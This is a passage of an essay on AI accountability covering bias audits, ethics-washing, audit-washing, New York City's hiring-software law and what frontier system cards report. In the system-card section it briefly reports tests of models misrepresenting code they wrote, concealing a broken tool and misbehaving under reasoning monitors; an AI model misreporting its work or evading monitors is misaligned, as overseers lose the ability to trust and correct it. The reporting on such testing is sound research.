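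*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

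This is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that public criticism works. All three companies named in the audit narrowed the gaps it had exposed, while two competitors that had not been named still had large ones. But the researchers did not choose the companies at random, and some might have updated their programs anyway. The companies had no duty to answer to the researchers, so they faced the informal kind of pressure that Bovens counts as a possible consequence.

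The audit offered nothing directly to people the programs had already misclassified. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that accountability should include ways to obtain consent and redress, but that these were not their focus. They defined accountability, for their purposes, as reporting results by group and working to close the gaps, which does not give anyone a right to question the company.

Greater accuracy may also do little for people who object to the technology itself. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found African Americans were more likely than others to be subject to police face recognition searches. A program that worked equally well on everyone would not change whom the police choose to search for.

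### Internal audits and the case for outsiders

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an end-to-end framework for companies to audit their own AI systems. Five of its nine authors, including Mitchell and Gebru, had also worked on model cards. Internal auditors may be able to examine a system before its release and see records that the company would never publish. The company benefits first, because it can fix faults before they cause trouble, and the public benefits if it does.

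Deborah Raji, who led that work, was also the first author of *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which warned against relying on internal audits alone. The paper argued that such audits give priority at most to the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce the company's legal liability. A company that sells software to the police, for example, will naturally attend to what officers want. The residents those officers watch are not its customers and may want something quite different.

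Audits by hired outsiders can have the same weakness. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit and required anyone who wanted to see the results, including applicants who had failed its assessments, to sign a confidentiality agreement. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a test method that it attributed to a civil liberties group. This claim did not address the legal complaints about how the company had obtained its photographs.

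Raji and colleagues looked to other industries for better ways to choose and pay auditors. They drew on a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. They therefore favoured having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or paying them from a central fund. They also wanted auditors to have access to companies' systems, and a register of results open to the public or available on request. They thought journalists, law firms and public interest groups could qualify as auditors, since academics might pursue questions that interest other academics more than the communities concerned.

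These proposals come closer than any datasheet or model card to giving affected people a role of their own. Raji and colleagues suggested a national system for outsiders to report harm from algorithms. They recognised that people often do not know that an algorithm was involved, and may struggle to describe or prove what went wrong. In American cities, residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to complain about the condition of their streets. A system that waited for complaints could therefore overlook the people with the worst problems, so regulators would have to seek out their views.

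The reports would mainly help regulators decide which systems to audit, and regulators could base penalties on the results. A harmed person would have somewhere to complain, but would still need another rule or a lawsuit to get a decision reversed. Outside investigators have also helped with lawsuits. In a settlement with Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union, representing housing groups, a trade union and individual job seekers, had to demand access to study discrimination in how the company delivered advertisements.

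Such work takes time and money that few affected people have. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects that audits place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. This is partly true even of the most successful example, in which Buolamwini and Gebru had to build a new set of photographs to expose faults that three well-resourced companies could have looked for on their own.

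## Ethics-washing and audit-washing

A company can publish a model card or hire an auditor for the sake of its reputation without changing its practices. Critics call this ethics-washing, after greenwashing, in which a polluting business advertises itself as environmentally friendly. The charge is easy to make but hard to test, because a company making a sincere effort and one that only wants to look responsible may publish much the same document.

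### Ethics as an escape from regulation

Companies and governments were publishing large numbers of AI ethics statements when Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, wrote the 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Wagner argued that many of these statements served as an easy alternative to law, and that organisations could choose whichever principles suited them. Wagner did not think all such commitments were worthless, and the essay lists features that would make them more credible, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear relationship to existing law.

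Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made a similar accusation as a member of the group of 52 experts that the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. By his count, only four of them were ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected, and the final text referred only to "critical concerns". In April 2019 Metzinger called the result ethics-washing in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, though he also thought that no other country had produced anything better. The EU later banned social scoring in its AI Act, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation, though they may have delayed it.

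The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied to the critics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), which describes ethics-bashing as dismissing ethics altogether because companies abuse the word. Bietti argued that this repeats the companies' mistake of reducing ethics to a tool of self-regulation and forgetting that it is also a way of reasoning about what is right. This seems correct, since people make a moral argument when they call a company's ethics board a sham or demand a law against discrimination. By the same reasoning, the misuse of model cards is a poor reason to stop writing them.

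### Three conditions

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, describe ethics-washing as the use of ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". This suggests three conditions that an accuser should be able to meet:

1. An organisation claims in public to act responsibly.
2. Neither the claim nor any procedure behind it binds the organisation's decisions.
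3. The organisation benefits, for example through a better reputation, more sales or the absence of stricter rules.

A company can meet the first condition by talking about safety instead of ethics, and some critics therefore speak of safetywashing. Wilfley and colleagues searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16, while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. These counts cover only how a company describes itself, so they cannot establish whether anything binds it.

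A procedure binds an organisation if it can stop or change something the organisation wants to do. Suppose a bank appoints an ethics board to review its lending software. If the board can block a launch, it binds the bank, even if it has not yet had reason to do so. If managers can overrule the board at will, and the bank advertises the board to its customers, the bank probably meets all three conditions. An outsider would want to know who has the authority to halt a launch, whether the bank set its standards before it saw the test results, and whether it has ever changed a plan because of them.

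Honest but weak work does not meet the second condition. A small team might test its model on a single dataset, admit this in its model card, and postpone the release when the model does badly. The team does not exaggerate the results, and it acts on them.

The conditions also leave out intent. In everyday speech, an accusation of whitewashing implies dishonesty, and intent does matter for blame and for some legal claims, such as fraud. However, outsiders can rarely find out what managers intended, and a sincere company can mislead a borrower as thoroughly as a cynical one, so it makes sense to judge ethics-washing by its effects, provided the accuser makes clear that this is not necessarily a charge of lying. Sincerity is a weaker excuse if the bank keeps advertising its board after someone has pointed out to it that the board has no power.

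### Company documents in front of lawyers and campaigners

Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, asked 19 people who scrutinise companies for a living what they thought of such documents. Thirteen came from civil society organisations and six were lawyers with experience of AI regulation. In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, participants first described the questions an ideal document would answer. They then chose one of five types of document (Google's model cards or data cards, Microsoft's datasheets or transparency notes, or Meta's system cards) and thought aloud while reading a completed example.

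The participants thought the documents were valuable but had many worries, which the researchers grouped into four barriers. The first was that companies treated the people affected by their systems as secondary. One participant was glad that model cards addressed some of the harms in Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, but said that community groups feared more than inaccuracy: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Others wanted to know how customers would use a model, because the harm would occur in use.

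Participants also suspected companies of choosing their least problematic models to document. A reader of Meta's card for the Instagram feed noticed that it gave only some of the rules for choosing posts, and wondered whether Meta had disclosed only the harmless rules. Companies have an incentive to be selective, because a document that acknowledges a harm may be used against them in court. Several participants wanted to see documentation for unfinished or controversial models, which would benefit most from outside criticism.

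The third barrier was too much faith in transparency. One researcher called it the least controversial demand campaigners and policymakers can make, and said it was often unclear what anyone did with the information. A lawyer who read Microsoft's note on software that detects emotion in text thought the software's limitations were so serious that listing them was not enough to justify selling it.

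Finally, participants felt that some documents passed responsibility to the reader. A transparency note began by emphasising the choices a system's owner can make, but one participant would have preferred to read about the choices Microsoft had made.

One civil society lawyer thought that companies used these documents to "head off stronger regulation", which is nearly identical to Wagner's accusation. But this was an outsider's opinion about motives, and the study did not examine whether the documents had changed any company's decisions. The study therefore supports the third condition of ethics-washing more than the second.

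The sample was also small, and 16 of the 19 participants worked in the United States. The researchers did the work at Microsoft, which had written some of the documents, and a few people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. Kawakami and colleagues think those who agreed may have been unusually sympathetic to the industry's efforts. If so, a broader sample might have been more critical. The participants also spoke on behalf of people harmed by AI but had not necessarily been harmed themselves.

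### How an audit can give false assurance

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu extended the charge of ethics-washing to audits in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) defines audit-washing as an audit giving false assurance by lending credibility to an inadequate system. Vague standards, a narrow scope and auditors who depend on the company for their fees can all cause it, even if nobody intends it.

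A vague standard is a problem because it may be impossible to fail. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a statistical test. The auditor presumes, for instance, that a program treats men and women equally, and decides how strong the contrary evidence must be to reject that presumption. Requiring stronger evidence lets more faulty programs pass but fails fewer sound ones. If the standard sets no threshold for the evidence and does not require the auditor to set one, almost any result can pass.

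A narrow scope can produce a true but misleading report, like the one on the supermarket's hiring program. Restricted access has a similar effect. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to submit inputs they choose and see the outputs. Even that access would not show what the developers intended or whether they had followed good practice.

Companies often set the scope of their own audits. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that HireVue decided what its auditor, the consultancy ORCAA, would cover. Critics found the audit too general to support any specific demand, and accused HireVue of misrepresenting it. HireVue announced changes, including an end to the analysis of candidates' faces, only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. An auditor who objects to a client's terms risks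 losing the work to a competitor who accepts them.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 is a good test of whether making audits compulsory solves these problems. New York City passed it in late 2021 and began to apply it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. It applies to employers in the city that use certain kinds of software to help decide whom to hire or promote, and gives them two main duties:

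1. They must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the software's results by race, by sex and by the two combined, and must post the audit on their websites.
2. They must notify applicants that they use the software.

The auditor may have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, although the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that the auditor divides the software's selection rate for one group by the highest selection rate for any group. In the invented supermarket case, the program recommended 28% of women and 30% of men, so the ratio for women is 28/30, or about 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If the program recommended 15% of applicants over 50 and 30%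 of those under 40, the ratio for the older group would be 0.5. But Local Law 144 does not require an audit by age, so the rejected 54-year-old might never see that figure.

The law also does not set a minimum ratio. An employer whose software scores 0.5 for Black women can publish that number and use the software without violating Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under discrimination law. Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, and employers do not have to offer them a human assessment unless another law requires it.

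About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%). Consumer Reports, a consumer group that worked on the study, gives different counts in *New Research* (14 audits and 12 notices among 267 employers), but the rates are similar.

Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets one of these conditions, and two employers with identical software may decide differently. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer should have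 posted one.

They give seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. An employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided the law did not apply to it, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have completed an audit but withheld it, notified applicants by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) adds that the law led some employers to avoid the tools.

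Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason to hide them, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Consumer Reports cites research suggesting that many hiring tools do not reach 0.8. If so, the published audits would amount to audit-washing even if every one is accurate, because they make hiring software in general look fairer than it is.

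Later evidence is not much more encouraging. Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered every public audit they knew of by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, had a public audit, though some may not have needed one.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025 the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, AI Audits USA reports.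 The Comptroller wrote in a newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI, which often left applicants unaware of it.

The city had relied mainly on complaints, which have the weaknesses Raji and colleagues described, but has since promised more proactive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and notices, but by itself it would not extend the audits to age or disability, or oblige an employer to act on a bad result.

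### DNA software that met the standard

A more detailed standard can also fail, as Jin and colleagues found when they studied software that American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA. Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by its probability if someone else did instead. A ratio far above 1 counts against the suspect. The makers of STRmix, one such program, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

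A laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. In 2020 a standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for the tests. Jin and colleagues compared five public reports on STRmix with this standard, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland.

| What the standard envisages | What the laboratories did |
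|---|---|
| Testing the software together with the analyst who operates it | Two gave the program the true number of contributors, which an analyst normally has to estimate |
| Defining acceptable performance in advance | They often called results "expected" without having stated an expectation |
| Testing enough samples | One measured consistency on a single four-person sample, another on eight samples |
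| Judging whether the results are acceptable | None described any failure as unacceptable |
| Limiting use to the kinds of sample on which the software is reliable | None used the failures it observed to set such limits |
| Letting outsiders check the work | They often left out details of the samples and results |

Omitting the analyst could matter a great deal. In the later New York report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. In several of those 25 mixtures, the software missed people whose DNA was present. The Maryland laboratory reported that up to 16% of results wrongly excluded a contributor and up to 1.3% wrongly implicated a non-contributor, and concluded that the software had performed as expected.

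Jin and colleagues judged that all five reports could still count as compliant. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and a laboratory can do either with very little testing. The standard also refers to determining the software's limitations but does not require laboratories to state them.

This conclusion depends on Jin and colleagues' choice to generally resolve ambiguities in the laboratory's favour. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with the standard, and three of the five reports are older than it. The study therefore shows what the standard's wording permits, but not that the standard made anyone's testing worse or that an accreditation body would accept these reports. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them relevant experience but perhaps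 also a stake in the argument.

Still, compliance can affect a trial. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had established. Those defendants benefited directly from an audit that set limits. A report without such limits reassures the judge but leaves the defence with much less basis for challenging the results.

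### Which audits led to consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of a much wider range of audits. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. Only some of the audits had led to changes in a product, a policy or the law.

Journalists had the most success. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American news organisations, led to regulatory action and the abolition of some systems. In one settlement, the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. In another case, the authorities dropped an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich patients in cities. Regulators can also act on their own findings, as when the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok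 £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

Academic audits had less obvious effects, partly because few made specific demands. Only 14% of the abstracts of papers that audited a product, model or algorithm contained the word "accountability". Buolamwini and Gebru's audit was an exception, and Raji and Buolamwini argued in its successor for naming companies publicly. The effects of commercial audits were mostly unclear, and one law firm advertises its work as "privileged and confidential".

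The comparison is not entirely fair to academics. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings systematically but chose prominent examples from the other fields, where successes are easier to find, so they cannot say what proportion of journalists' audits succeed. They also argue that the type of auditor matters less than the choice of target, the scope of the audit and how the auditor communicates the results. Audits tended to have more effect when they named a particular system and made specific demands. The auditor's relationship with the people harmed also mattered.

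The legal cases come closest to giving affected people redress. Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings cases against technology companies and governments, helped to reverse the grades an algorithm had assigned to A-level students and to end the Home Office's use of an algorithm to sort visa applications. In Idaho, an algorithm had determined cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the state and obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts.

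## What frontier system cards report about everyday harm and catastrophic risk

Frontier developers still report tests for bias and for harm to individual users, but recent system cards give far more space to weapons, cyberattacks and the model's own conduct. Privacy no longer has the separate heading that OpenAI gave it in 2023. Children's safety and mental health now have their own sections, which the GPT-4 card lacked.

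### OpenAI's cards in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI sorted the risks in the GPT-4 card under twelve headings, including one for bias and one for privacy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is much longer and lists the first page of each section. The table below counts a heading if its title names the topic. For the 2026 card, it also gives section length, measured from the section's first page to the first page of the next. Counting by title is crude because it misses anything OpenAI wrote about bias under another title.

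| Topic | GPT-4 card, March 2023 | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | One of twelve headings | No heading in the first nine sections, which end on page 70 |
| Privacy | One heading | No heading in the first nine sections |
| User wellbeing | No heading; encouragement of self-harm came under harmful content | Two headings, on users under 18 (two pages) and mental health (less than a page) |
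| Dangerous capabilities | Two headings, on weapons and cybersecurity | The tenth section, which starts on page 71 |
| Alignment | One heading, on "risky emergent behaviors" | Two sections, 51 pages |

The two alignment sections fill almost three-quarters of the first 70 pages. One reports tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest about its work, and the other reports tests of whether people can tell from the model's written reasoning that it is misbehaving.

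Part of the reason is that models now do more. GPT-4 mostly wrote text for a person to read, whereas GPT-6 Astra can operate software with little supervision, so it has more opportunities to do damage. OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and the company's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the previous model.

Some of the tests on these pages check whether the model misrepresents code it has written or conceals that its search tool is broken. Such failures could waste an ordinary customer's time and money, but they are not catastrophes. Counting every page on alignment as a page on catastrophic risk would therefore exaggerate the change since 2023.

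Even so, little remains on privacy or bias. OpenAI says its filters reduce personal information in the training data, but gives no figures. Its tests of harmful requests include hateful content, but they measure what a user can get the model to produce, not whether the model treats a woman's job application worse than a man's.

The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, puts catastrophic risk nearer the front. Its assessment of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and of AI's ability to improve itself comes straight after the introductory sections. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that this assessment is now second in the card's numbering, ahead of model safety and alignment, and that it was tenth in September. The order doesn't show how much space each topic gets, but readers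 who stop early will now see the assessment of catastrophic risk and miss the tests on teenagers.

### The pages of a Claude card

A fuller count is possible for Anthropic's cards. Anthropic published a card on 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5.1. The card has 195 pages from the start of the introduction to the start of the appendix. The same method divides these pages as follows.

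| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and overall catastrophic risk | 31 |
| Cyberattacks and safeguards against them | 14 |
| Harmful requests in general | 5 |
| Child safety | 2 |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 4 |
| Political bias, social bias and elections | 7 |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 |
| Alignment | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
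| General capabilities, such as coding and mathematics | 40 |

Anthropic devotes 45 pages, or 23% of the total, to dangerous capabilities and another 25% to alignment. Child safety, mental health and bias together get 13 pages, or just under 7%, which is half as many as the model's possible interests and feelings get.

Only three of the seven pages on bias and elections cover social stereotypes. They report results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. A question might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to order a taxi with a phone, then ask which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. If the text does not give the answer, the correct response is that there is not enough information to tell.

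This is a sensible test, but the rejected 54-year-old could not use it to learn how a hiring program built on Claude would rate people her age. The program's maker would have to test that separately, because the ratings depend on the instructions and applications the maker gives the model.

Bias is also hard to find in the executive summary, which most readers probably read first and many may not read past. Over four pages, Anthropic gives a separate verdict on chemical and biological weapons, on the automation of AI research and on alignment. The word "bias" appears once, in a list of what the company tested, and Anthropic reports only that results for the whole group of tests were mixed. The card has no heading on privacy or the environment.

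Anthropic released the next version on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its card seems to keep the same structure, since the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again starts with catastrophic risks and cyberattacks and covers harmful requests later.

Two companies cannot represent the whole industry. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. Some cards mainly listed capability scores, while others concentrated on safety tests or the decision to release the model. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was xAI's first Grok model with an extensive card.

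### How much detail developers give

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) graded how much detail developers gave. Page counts are a poor guide to quality because a short section can be more precise than a long one. The paper covered 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and 248 later sources such as academic papers and public rankings. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 combined a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models.

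The researchers looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the topic |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias |
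| 2 | A concrete result, with little about how the developer obtained it |
| 3 | Enough detail for a reader to understand the test and its context |

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64. The same gap appeared in all seven areas in a statistical model. The developers' average apparently includes some of their later publications, since companies' release reports alone averaged 0.56. Release reports from universities averaged 0.77, and those from government bodies averaged 0.36.

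The gap between developers and outsiders is real but probably smaller than the two averages suggest. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers on each kind of impact and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias in language models will naturally describe its bias tests in detail, while a developer's report has to cover everything about a new model and received a zero for each topic it left out. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where readers can find good information than of outsiders being more conscientious.

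Scores also varied widely between developers. In a sample of 16, Google had the highest overall average at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. The frontier companies did better on bias than on most other topics, with Google scoring 2.0, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. Anthropic scored 0.11 on privacy and zero on both environmental costs and labour.

Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used in training or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned these workers, and outside studies hardly covered them either. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes a paragraph on crowd workers, in which the company promises to use only platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces. The paragraph would probably score a 1 because it gives no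 figures for pay or hours.

### The fall in bias reporting

Reuel and colleagues concluded that developers were reporting less on social impact over time, especially on bias and environmental effects. The quarterly averages for reports published with new models are as follows.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Unequal performance | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
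| Q2 2023 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Q3 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Q4 2023 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Q1 2024 | 18 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| Q2 2024 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Q4 2024 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Q1 2025 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Q2 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
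| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The bias score fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter. Neither change alone is a fair summary. The 1.5 is based on only four models, and the score had already dropped to 0.55 by the next quarter. The rebound is based on 11 models in a single quarter, and the improvement may not last.

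Yearly averages, with each quarter weighted by its number of models, are steadier. The score for bias reporting fell from 0.87 in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024, then stayed about the same, at 0.57 in the first three quarters of 2025. The score for reporting on environmental costs fell much further, from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025.

The mix of developers also changed from quarter to quarter. If several small developers with sparse documentation release models in the same quarter, the average drops even if no developer discloses less than before. Reuel and colleagues therefore also tracked individual companies. Meta reported in some detail on bias in its earlier models OPT, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. This is stronger evidence of a decline than the quarterly averages, because it compares each company with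 its own past.

Unequal performance, meaning worse results for some groups than for others, is the category closest to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted reported. Reporting on it shows no clear decline after 2023, with yearly average scores of 0.61, 0.74 and 0.68. But two of the highest scores went to BigScience and Cohere, which are known for multilingual models, so much of this reporting may compare performance across languages. Such comparisons are useful to speakers of languages like Swahili, but they would not have exposed the failures that Buolamwini and Gebru found.

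The scores measure only how much developers wrote, so a company could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a bad test, and a quarterly average could rise while the models became more biased. Some of the researchers had also worked on models or evaluations in the study, though they applied the same procedure to all of them.

### Why developers report less

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee at a company said bias was not a priority at the moment and, given the political climate, was "something we downplay". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies published nothing about it for fear of looking bad.

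Concern for their reputation can also lead companies to do more testing. One interviewee said that businesses worry about being embarrassed by toxic AI output, and that toxicity is already part of their risk management. Bias and unequal performance pose less reputational risk because they are harder to notice. A hiring program that slightly underrates older applicants may go unnoticed for years, while a chatbot's racist reply is easy to screenshot and share. This may help explain why sensitive content was the most consistently reported topic.

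Some reasons were more practical. Bias depends heavily on context, and one interviewee thought there were no proper tests for it. Others mentioned the time needed to design new tests and the lack of research staff. These difficulties are real, particularly for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks, but they do not explain why developers don't report environmental impacts, which several of them reported in earlier years.

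An interviewee from a company gave perhaps the most general explanation, that tests of social impact often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If so, developers will put most of their effort into the topics that customers and regulators ask about, and the law now requires the largest of them to provide information about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk could displace bias in this way, but nobody the paper quotes in its main text gave this as the reason for the decline.

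### Missing evidence for displacement

The study cannot show whether reporting on catastrophic risk displaced reporting on everyday harm, because Reuel and colleagues did not score the former. They found outside tests by groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but excluded them because the tests covered topics such as biosecurity. Bias scores may have fallen and pages on biological weapons increased for separate reasons. For example, a company under political pressure might have cut its bias section even if nobody had worried about AI and pandemics.

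A researcher could make a stronger case for displacement by scoring both kinds of reporting on one scale for the same company over several years. It would also help to know whether staff moved from one kind of test to the other, or whether bias reporting fell more at companies that had adopted safety frameworks. Many of the models in the study came from universities, non-profits and smaller companies with no such framework, so these organizations could serve as a comparison group.

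The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators of openness, gives another reason for caution. The indicators range from the data and labour behind a model to how customers use it. Reuel and colleagues point out that the index covers risk tests only in broad categories and that its 2024 edition assessed 14 models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the indicators and the list of companies had changed. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power.

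That secrecy has no obvious connection with a new interest in catastrophic risk. Competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits explain it at least as well, and might also explain part of the decline in reporting on bias and the environment. Developers may simply have become less open about anything that could be used against them.

### Children, self-harm and mental health

The same cards now give more space to some everyday harms. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The new model did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI also tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends, so the model has to detect the danger from the whole conversation.

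In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests for emotional reliance and mental health after the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI, an update to ChatGPT had reduced inadequate responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. By October 2026, OpenAI had added a test called MentalHealthBench to its card for the smaller GPT-6 models.

Developers also report regressions. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. Safety instructions on the company's website, claude.ai, improved the results. A business that builds a product on the model would have to write such instructions itself.

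A parent would still find it hard to learn from these tests how safe a chatbot is. OpenAI builds them from unusually difficult conversations and warns that the results do not indicate how often the model fails in normal use. A model that scores 90% could therefore fail one teenager in ten thousand or one in a hundred. The tests are useful for comparing one model with the next, which mainly helps the developer.

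The harms that gained space mostly happen to a company's own users. Developers have strong reasons to protect these users, since a teenager's death after months of conversations with a chatbot could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program may never have used the model behind it, and she would probably complain to the supermarket rather than the model's developer. This explanation fits the contrast between mental health and bias fairly well. It does not fit privacy, which had a section in the GPT-4 card, because a leak of personal information can harm users too.

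### A new model card in the old style

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Older systems compare an image with a database of known material, so they cannot recognise new images. Platforms and investigators use classifiers like this one to find such images, decide which cases are most urgent and identify victims. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit.

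The company also published a model card that gave the program's intended uses, limitations and results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card because developers in the field had published almost nothing like it. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the original work on model cards, was a co-author.

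The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the test images are representative, the program gives Black children considerably less protection.

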